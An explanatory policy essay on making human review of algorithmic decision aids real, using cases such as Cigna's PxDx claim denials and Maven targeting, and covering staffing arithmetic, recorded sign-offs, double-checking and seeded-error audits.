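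CENTCOM and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also uses more publicly available information and applies stricter checks before it authorises strikes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope targets will be checked automatically against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch.

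There is little public evidence of how accurate Maven is. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and recognising a truck in a photograph doesn't show whether software can notice that a database entry is ten years out of date. Even a crude comparison might help with that second task.

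Even if software makes target recommendations more accurate, more civilians could die if commanders use the time saved to strike more targets. Suppose planners wrongly identify 2% of 100 targets, and software halves that rate but lets them strike 1,000. Mistaken strikes would rise from two to ten. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success, and that operators had too little time to review each target.

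The changes to Maven also leave the original fault partly in place, because Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst sees an alert and removes a school from one day's list, the school could reappear on another list unless someone corrects the source. The reported changes also don't restore the civilian-protection staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes another unreleased Pentagon report, according to which the department's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. Those records could have helped show whether the new tools were reducing mistakes.

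## Recorded sign-off: what a signature must attest and who must sign

A signature proves only that somebody clicked a button, not that she read the file, had time to read it or could have said no. Yet an organization can point to it as proof that a person made the decision. A recorded sign-off, by contrast, is a stored statement in which a named person approves a decision and says what she checked.

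### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna refused certain bills. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds.

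According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter signed by a Cigna medical director saying that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

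In its public reply, Cigna described PxDx as simple code matching that involves no algorithms or AI. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also said that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

This is a fair defence of the matching rule. If a claim fails because a clinic entered the wrong code, a second doctor has little to add. But Cigna also said that its medical directors review the mismatches. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped design the system, told ProPublica that they are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". If Muney is right, an honest letter would have named the executive who approved the list of diagnoses and admitted that no doctor had opened the file. Regulators could then have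 asked whether that was legal. Another former official who helped conceive the system said that his colleagues had thought it might be in "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

Patients sued in July 2023, arguing that Cigna had promised them a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that doctors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that even under the standard most generous to Cigna, the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

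Drozd ruled at an early stage, when he had to take most of the patients' allegations as true, including the 1.2 seconds. He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, among them the lead plaintiff, so only the other three could continue with this argument. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The admission matters more than the label because the patients say a doctor was supposed to judge medical necessity.

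One of the three remaining patients left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides proposed new dates in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The other two patients would ask by 29 October to represent everyone in the same position, and written arguments on that request would run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

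### How many reviewers the work needs

A manager can find out before launch whether reviewers will have time to review anything. Suppose an agency's software flags 1,200 claims a week, and four reviewers each have 30 hours a week to read them. Together they have 120 hours, or 7,200 minutes, which leaves 6 minutes per claim. If a proper review takes 25 minutes, the agency needs

(1,200 × 25) / (30 × 60) = 16.7, or about 17 reviewers.

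The 25-minute figure should come from timing careful reviewers on real files. If the budget holder sets it, they can choose a number that fits the staff they already have.

The agency could hire 13 more people, or raise the threshold until the tool flags only 288 claims a week, the number four people can read. If clerks collected the documents first, cutting each review to 12.5 minutes, nine reviewers would be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the type of oversight to the stakes, with a person deciding each case that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. Any flagged claims that nobody has time to read should then go through the ordinary process, as if the tool had not flagged them.

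If nobody chooses, the four reviewers will skim. The shortage of time results from the volume of flags and the size of the team, which other people set, though each reviewer may feel that she is cutting corners. Whoever set those numbers should therefore sign for them. The signature should also cover the resulting gap between the time available and the time needed, because an official who has to write "6 minutes available, 25 needed" can't later say that staff weighed every claim with care.

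Even 17 reviewers could be too few, because the calculation uses averages. Some claims take an hour, and flags may arrive in bursts after a data update. The agency should repeat the calculation every week with the real figures and stop sending flags when the backlog passes a fixed limit.

### What the signature should say

A useful sign-off makes specific statements that could turn out to be false. For a refused benefit claim, it might contain these:

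| Statement | Who makes it | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| I read the medical report and the employer's reply, but not the earlier claims | Caseworker | File-opening log; questions about a sample of cases |
| I could have paid this claim without asking anyone | Caseworker | A trial run of the "pay" option |
| The caseworker had 38 minutes for this claim | Software, with room for her to correct it | Log times; that day's caseload |
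| Nobody loses pay, a good appraisal or a contract for rejecting a flag or declining to sign | Manager | Appraisals, targets and dismissals |
| I chose this threshold and this weekly volume, and they leave enough time for a proper review | The officials who chose them | Flag counts; staff rota; timing tests |

The last row of the ministry's ownership table would need two names, because one official sets the threshold and another sets the caseload. They can sign a statement once for a given period, and the software can attach it to each decision made under those settings. Their signatures record who is responsible for the conditions in which the caseworker made the decision, but don't approve any individual refusal.

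The statement about penalties has to come from the manager. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, but it sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who double-checked cases that nurses had marked for denial. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, an error that would almost certainly have led Cigna to deny the baby coverage for an epilepsy evaluation. Day said that in late 2020 her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. A doctor in that position might sign a statement that she was free to refuse because she feared the consequences of not signing.

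If a caseworker declines to sign, the case should go to the manager who set her caseload. If unsigned claims instead count as refused after ten days, not signing has the same effect as signing a refusal.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (which boredom or exhaustion can take away), and the intention to do the job properly. In their view, someone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the result. This gives a simple test of whether a signature should shift any blame. A caseworker whose "pay" button doesn't work, or who couldn't have known that the income data was old, does not become responsible by signing.

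No signature can establish the fourth condition. An auditor can look for reasons to doubt it, such as a bonus for fast refusals.

Requiring more detail can also backfire, because caseworkers who must tick five boxes for every refusal will tick them all without reading them, much as doctors clear drug alerts. The software should fill in the information it already has, so that the caseworker only has to write what she examined and what she skipped. It should never let her sign a batch of refusals with a single click.

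### Screens with only one real option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available choices affects the person choosing. They asked 274 people to watch ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action. There were six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

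Participants then rated their moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly. They also felt that they had known less and had less to do with the crash. But they did not hold the AI's developer any more responsible.

A screen that only lets a caseworker press "approve" therefore seems likely to weaken her sense that the decision is hers. One alternative may be enough to restore it, but that alternative has to work. Everyone in the experiment could also reject all the actions, but that would not have saved the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. A "reject" button that sends a claim back to the same queue is probably no better. The ministry's screen should let the caseworker pay the claim, refuse it or ask for a named document, with similar effort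 for each and nothing selected in advance.

Participants with several actions also felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions could have prevented. A vendor could exploit this by adding buttons that change nothing, which would make reviewers feel responsible for outcomes they don't control. The reviewer would then be in a moral crumple zone and might even think she deserved the blame. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

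The participants were not drone operators, and no real drone crashed. The study measured how responsible they felt, which could differ from how carefully they worked or how much others would blame them. The group with one action was the fastest and most accurate over the first nine flights because the AI always left the right action available. With a fraud flag that is usually wrong, an approve-only screen would make reviewers usually wrong too. But if a tool is as reliable as the AI was in those flights, a signature may be unnecessary. It might be more honest to let the software decide and have the official who chose it answer for the errors.

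### Bankers and chief executives

Finance has longer experience of holding named senior people accountable. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager in a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

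The closest case to a decision aid involves the bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, leaving many unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the risks of relying on the supplier. Abarca was responsible for making sure that the supplier's assurances were sound, even though he did not run its systems himself. An official who buys a fraud model on the vendor's word is in much the same position.

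Such penalties are rare. Most of the banks and insurers that the Bank of England's regulatory arm surveyed in 2020 thought the regime had improved behaviour, but companies may not want to tell a regulator that its rules don't work. Banks also faced many other new rules after the financial crisis, so it is hard to isolate the effect of named responsibility.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. They state that they have reviewed the report, that it contains no material falsehood as far as they know, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully makes a false certification can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

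The words "as far as they know" let signers plead ignorance. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud charges, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. The verdict may have been right on the evidence, but the case still shows why the British standard of reasonable steps suits decision aids better. An official who never asked how often the flags were wrong has failed to take a reasonable step.

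Some chief executives also ask their subordinates to certify the parts of a report they worked on. This can reveal problems, but it can also let the chief executive shift blame to the people who signed. The ministry should therefore require the official who sets the caseload to calculate for herself whether caseworkers had enough time, rather than rely on their statements that they did.

### Whether a second checker helps

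Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems, requires vendors to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't specify how much time the overseer should have.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in street-camera footage, Article 14 also requires at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially harmful. According to the Act's introductory notes, it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications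 automatically, but such a log might not show whether either person did more than click.

How much a second examiner adds depends on whether she checks independently. Suppose each examiner, working alone and carefully, misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But suppose the second examiner sees that the first has approved a match, and so checks properly only half the time. She then catches 35% of the false matches that reach her, and 19.5% get past both. If the first examiner also relaxes because a colleague will check, and misses 45%, about 29% get past both, which is roughly what one careful examiner would miss alone.

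Studies suggest this danger is real. In a simulated flying task, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding automation errors. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nearly 300 nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine in an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but the second nurse usually knew the first one's answer before starting. These checks did not reduce errors compared with checks by a single nurse. Independent checks were too rare for the study to show whether they work.

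An innocent lookalike can still fool two examiners who work separately, so the second would help more by looking for independent evidence of the kind Detroit requires. She shouldn't see the first examiner's conclusion until she has entered her own. If there are too few staff to check every case twice, the software can pick cases at random after the first examiner has signed, so that the first examiner can't know when signing which ones a colleague will check.

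### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and finds that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He also finds that because the policies are supposed to ensure that someone catches errors, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the harm.

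An experiment by Green and Chen (2019), described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, supports the first point. Participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

Green would make agencies justify the tool itself before anyone uses it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification and approve or reject it.

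Sterz and colleagues offer the best reply to this criticism. They accept much of it but call the evidence mixed, because operators in some studies did catch a system's mistakes and researchers have learned what helps them do it. If oversight fails when people lack power, knowledge or attention, the law can require that reviewers have all three, and a reviewer with only pseudo-options would no longer satisfy it.

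Green has the stronger argument about timing. An agency can claim that its reviewers meet all four conditions, but nobody will know whether they do until someone checks how many errors they catch. It makes sense to require that evidence before the tool affects real people. The two positions are closer than they look, though, since the conditions describe what an agency should arrange and Green's rule requires it to prove that the arrangement works.

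Some tools would fail even with good oversight. Under Robodebt, a reviewer with 25 minutes and a working "reject" button could have spared some people a false debt, but the department would still have treated averaged income as proof of debt for everyone else. Only someone with authority over the rule could have withdrawn it. This is another reason to require sign-off from both the people who chose the tool and the people who use it.

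Evidence from before launch can also go out of date. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes research in which people increasingly relied on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A team that caught most wrong flags in its first month might approve them a year later. The officials' signatures should therefore expire, perhaps every six months, and anyone who renews one should have to state how many wrong flags the reviewers have caught since the previous signature.

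## Testing whether the design works

Officials who renew a sign-off have to state how many wrong flags their reviewers caught, and they can't know that number without testing. Published research is a poor substitute, because most studies of human oversight are either conceptual or use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that a stop button exists and that staff know about automation bias. In an empirical test, staff oversee the system for a set time and researchers count how many bad outputs they catch. The test costs much more than the checklist, and an organization may have to repeat it after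 updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result.

This seems too trusting for benefit refusals, because a clear pass can be misleading. One check in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) is whether a person can take control of the system at any time. The ministry would pass because the caseworker in the invented log could override the flag, even with only nine minutes per claim. Langer and colleagues also warn that people can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The ministry should therefore write down before testing which results would make it change the tool or stop using it.

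### The responsibility rehearsal

The cheapest test takes about a day. The auditor picks a past decision that harmed someone, or borrows one from another agency if the tool is new. She asks each person involved, separately and in writing, who should explain each part of it to the claimant. She then compares their answers with the ownership table and the log. For the woman with the back injury, the results might look like this:

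| Claimant's question | Who the staff named | Owner in the table | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did nobody open my medical report? | The caseworker and the regional manager named each other | Caseworker for the decision, regional manager for the time | 40 claims that day |
| Why did the tool use old income data? | The data manager named the vendor | Data manager | Dismissed the warning on 13 February |
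| Why does a score of 0.70 count as a flag? | Everyone named the vendor | Head of claims operations | Set the threshold on 12 January |
| What does the tool count as fraud? | Nobody knew | Head of fraud policy | None |

The caseworker and the regional manager should each give part of the explanation about the medical report. The head of claims operations doesn't seem to realise that the threshold is her choice. Because the log has no entry for what counts as fraud, the head of fraud policy would have to answer from memory.

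The auditor should also have someone phone the ministry with the claimant's questions and time how long a named owner takes to reply, because staff may agree on who is responsible and still leave the claimant without an answer. Staff will probably be more candid in a rehearsal than when a lawsuit is pending, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

### Seeded errors

To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, the auditor can place seeded errors, which are known wrong recommendations, among the real ones. Suppose she seeds 200 wrong flags on honest claims, and reviewers catch 46 of them by paying the claim. The catch rate is 23%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points:

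1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200) = 0.058

The true rate is therefore probably between 17% and 29%. The range is wider if some caseworkers are much better than others, because 200 seeds shared among 12 people are not 200 independent tests. In every 10,000 claimants, the ministry's tool flags 980 honest people, and at a catch rate of 23% the ministry would refuse about 755 of them.

Suppose the ministry then gives reviewers more time and hopes to raise the rate to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 220 seeds before the change and 220 after it:

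7.85 × (0.23 × 0.77 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.23)² ≈ 220

The 7.85 comes from the 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance level. With 50 seeds in each group, the chance of detecting the improvement would be only about one in four. If seeds made up 5% of the 96 files that caseworkers read each day, caseworkers would need about nine weeks to read 220 seeds.

A reviewer could catch every wrong flag by paying every claim, so the auditor also needs fraudulent test claims with correct flags. Some test claims should have evidence missing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. People may also overlook missing information, and caseworkers need to notice when a medical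 report is missing.

Airports have long used seeds to test baggage screeners. The screening software projects stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they have caught one. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more of the projected weapons were also more likely to catch testers smuggling real ones. But screeners caught projected weapons more often than real ones, so a ministry's catch rate on seeds may overstate its real catch rate.

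One possible reason is that some seeds look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 projected images and found about a third unrealistic. But the effect on detection may be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that without badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

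Seeding may also make reviewers more alert when a tool is nearly always right. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeding makes errors less rare. The added alertness is useful, but it would probably fade if the ministry tested for a month and stopped.

### Testing without harming claimants or staff

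The auditor should never put a wrong flag on a real person's open claim. She can invent a claimant, or take a closed claim whose correct outcome she knows and change the identifying details. The software must hold back any letter or payment for these test claims and keep them out of the ministry's statistics and the vendor's training data.

Houston's crime laboratory takes care to disguise its test cases. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, sends them evidence from invented cases, aiming for 5% of their workload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the division names invented suspects using an online name generator and keeps test fingerprints and DNA out of national databases. The division also warns the police officers whose names it uses, in case an analyst calls them. A ministry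 would similarly need someone to pose as an invented claimant's employer on the phone.

Houston's analysts completed 901 test cases satisfactorily and recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat. They received a gift card for spotting a test and paid $1 for a wrong guess. The tests also revealed a weakness in procedure when a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff, so small councils would probably have to share one.

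Covert testing deceives staff about which cases are real, but they can still be told that they are being tested. The airport screeners knew about the projected weapons. The ministry should announce its programme, agree the rules with staff, and tell caseworkers after each decision if the file was a seed.

The ministry shouldn't use the results to decide anyone's pay or job. At many European airports, screeners who catch too few projected weapons must retrain and pass a test. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but decisions about individuals needed an average of 214 to reach the recommended reliability. At 5% seeding, each of the ministry's caseworkers would need more than two years to see that many.

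If the catch rate is 23%, the official who set the caseload should be the first to explain it. The auditor can also test managers, for example by putting an outdated income record in a test file and checking whether the data manager dismisses the warning.

### Override rates and other records

Managers may prefer to report how often staff override the tool, since that costs almost nothing to calculate, but the number proves little. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases:

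| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 54.2% | 15.3% | 69.5% |
| Overrode | 20.8% | 9.7% | 30.5% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

Participants overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, and made the correct decision 63.9% of the time. They would have been correct 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. At the same overall override rate, they would have been correct 94.5% of the time if they had overridden all the wrong advice, and 44.5% of the time if they had overridden only right advice.

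The auditor should therefore compare override rates for right and wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. More information doesn't always help them do so. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations and separate assessments of each car's photos and specifications, participants overrode less of the right advice (23%, down from 32%) but also less of the wrong advice (35%, down from 44%). Their accuracy improved because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Following the AI more often would do harm at the ministry, where reviewers should override the 86% of flags that are wrong.

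To fill in this table for real claims, the auditor must know which flags were right. The ministry, like DWP, would need a second team to re-examine a random sample of claims without seeing the flag or the first decision. When Houston's laboratory hid the first firearms examiner's conclusions from the second, the two initially disagreed in eight of 40 cases.

The auditor can also look for past cases when the tool was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about child maltreatment with a tool that sometimes displayed incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is encouraging evidence that people can catch a tool's errors in real work.

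Overrides can also show where particular reviewers go wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court decisions, describes a study in which some judges did better than an algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although that wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Training could target a habit like that.

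*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but give people little of it. It recommends checking how good overrides are, how often staff refer cases upwards, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. Review times are most useful when combined with seeded errors. If caseworkers catch 40% of these errors when they spend half an hour on a file and 10% when they spend five minutes, the caseload is probably part of the problem. Repeated wording is weaker evidence, because some of it will be standard legal phrases. Software can find reasons that copy one another or the tool's explanation, but someone has to read them.

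The auditor should also find out what happened to staff who overrode the aid. If managers questioned 30 of 100 overrides but only two of 100 decisions to follow a flag, caseworkers would have good reason to expect more blame for overriding. Twelve caseworkers have too few appraisals and dismissals for statistics to be much use, so she should also interview people who have left.

### Deciding some cases without the recommendation

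Even if reviewers catch most errors, the ministry might make better decisions without the tool. It can find out by hiding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared bail decisions made with and without a risk tool's recommendation in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when it was hidden, so most of the agreement was probably not deference. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

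Random selection also lets the auditor compare wrongful refusals, even though the ministry rarely learns which refused claimants were honest. The number of wrongful refusals in each group is the number of honest claimants minus the number of them the ministry paid. Both groups contain about the same number of honest claimants, so the auditor can subtract one group's wrongful refusals from the other's and that unknown number cancels out.

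Suppose each group has 1,000 claims. The auditor checks the paid claims and finds that 900 went to honest people when the flag was visible and 940 when it was hidden. Showing the flag therefore caused about 40 extra wrongful refusals, give or take 24, and the auditor learned this without re-examining any refusals. She should also compare how many fraudulent claims the ministry paid in each group.

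Such a trial can also show that a tool helps. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months, the teams could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children, and those whose scores were available had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions than the others. The teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score, and the score didn't lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. An auditor who looked only at how often the teams agreed with the score might have concluded that it was useless.

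This is good evidence from a real public service, although it comes from one county where about five people discuss each case. The improvement in the researchers' combined measure of harm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Hiding recommendations at random is fair as long as nobody knows whether they help. The ministry should set an end date for the trial so that it doesn't keep some claimants in the worse group after the answer is clear.

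### Combining the measures and matching them to the stakes

The measures can support one another. If a caseworker writes that she phoned the employer, an appeals officer can look for the call in the log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining an independent first judgment, reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, a manageable workload, and checks on a sample of agreements.

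But additional steps leave less time for reading. Suppose a first judgment takes two minutes, a written reason three and a sign-off one, and seeds add 5% more files. If the ministry still expects its 12 caseworkers to finish 96 real claims in six hours, the time for reading each file falls from 45 minutes to about 37:

(12 × 360) / (96 × 1.05) − 6 = 36.9

The ministry can hire more people, process fewer claims or drop a step. Testing staff with seeded errors can help it choose. If staff catch just as many errors without writing reasons, the three minutes spent writing them may be better spent reviewing the file, though a refused claimant still needs an explanation.

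A low-stakes tool needs much less:

| Measure | Low stakes, easy to undo | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Sending letters to the right department | Approving an air strike |
| Owner | One person for the whole tool | One person for each choice, and someone who can stop the tool |
| Log | Input, output, version and final action | Everything the decision-maker saw and did, with a copy held outside the organization |
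| Uncertainty | Overall error rate | Probability and data warnings for each case |
| Reasons | None | Independent evidence before each approval |
| Sign-off | None | The decision-maker and the officials who set the pace |
| Testing | Yearly check of 100 random cases | Rehearsal and seeded errors before launch, then regularly |

Benefit refusals should get most of the measures for irreversible decisions, since a refusal can lead to an eviction that paying the benefit later can't undo. Even sorting letters can have high stakes if one of them is an appeal with a deadline.

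### When not to use the tool

A measurable improvement may still be too small. If the ministry's reviewers caught 35% of wrong flags instead of 23%, they would still refuse about 637 of the 980 honest people flagged. To refuse fewer than 50, they would have to catch about 95%. If they can't, the ministry should use the tool only to choose which claims to check, and refuse a claim only on independent evidence.

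The ministry should abandon the tool if decisions are no better with it than without it, or if nobody has the authority and information to answer for an important choice. The higher rate of injury admissions among Colorado children without a visible score suggests that dropping a tool can also do harm, so the ministry should compare decisions with and without the tool before giving it up.

For irreversible decisions, the organization needs the rehearsal and seeded-error results before launch, because it can't undo mistakes it discovers later. It can run those tests on past or invented cases. If there isn't time to test the tool, or reviewers won't have time to check its recommendations, the organization shouldn't use it for those decisions. Someone other than the official who bought the tool should have the power to stop its use, since that official would be judging her own purchase.
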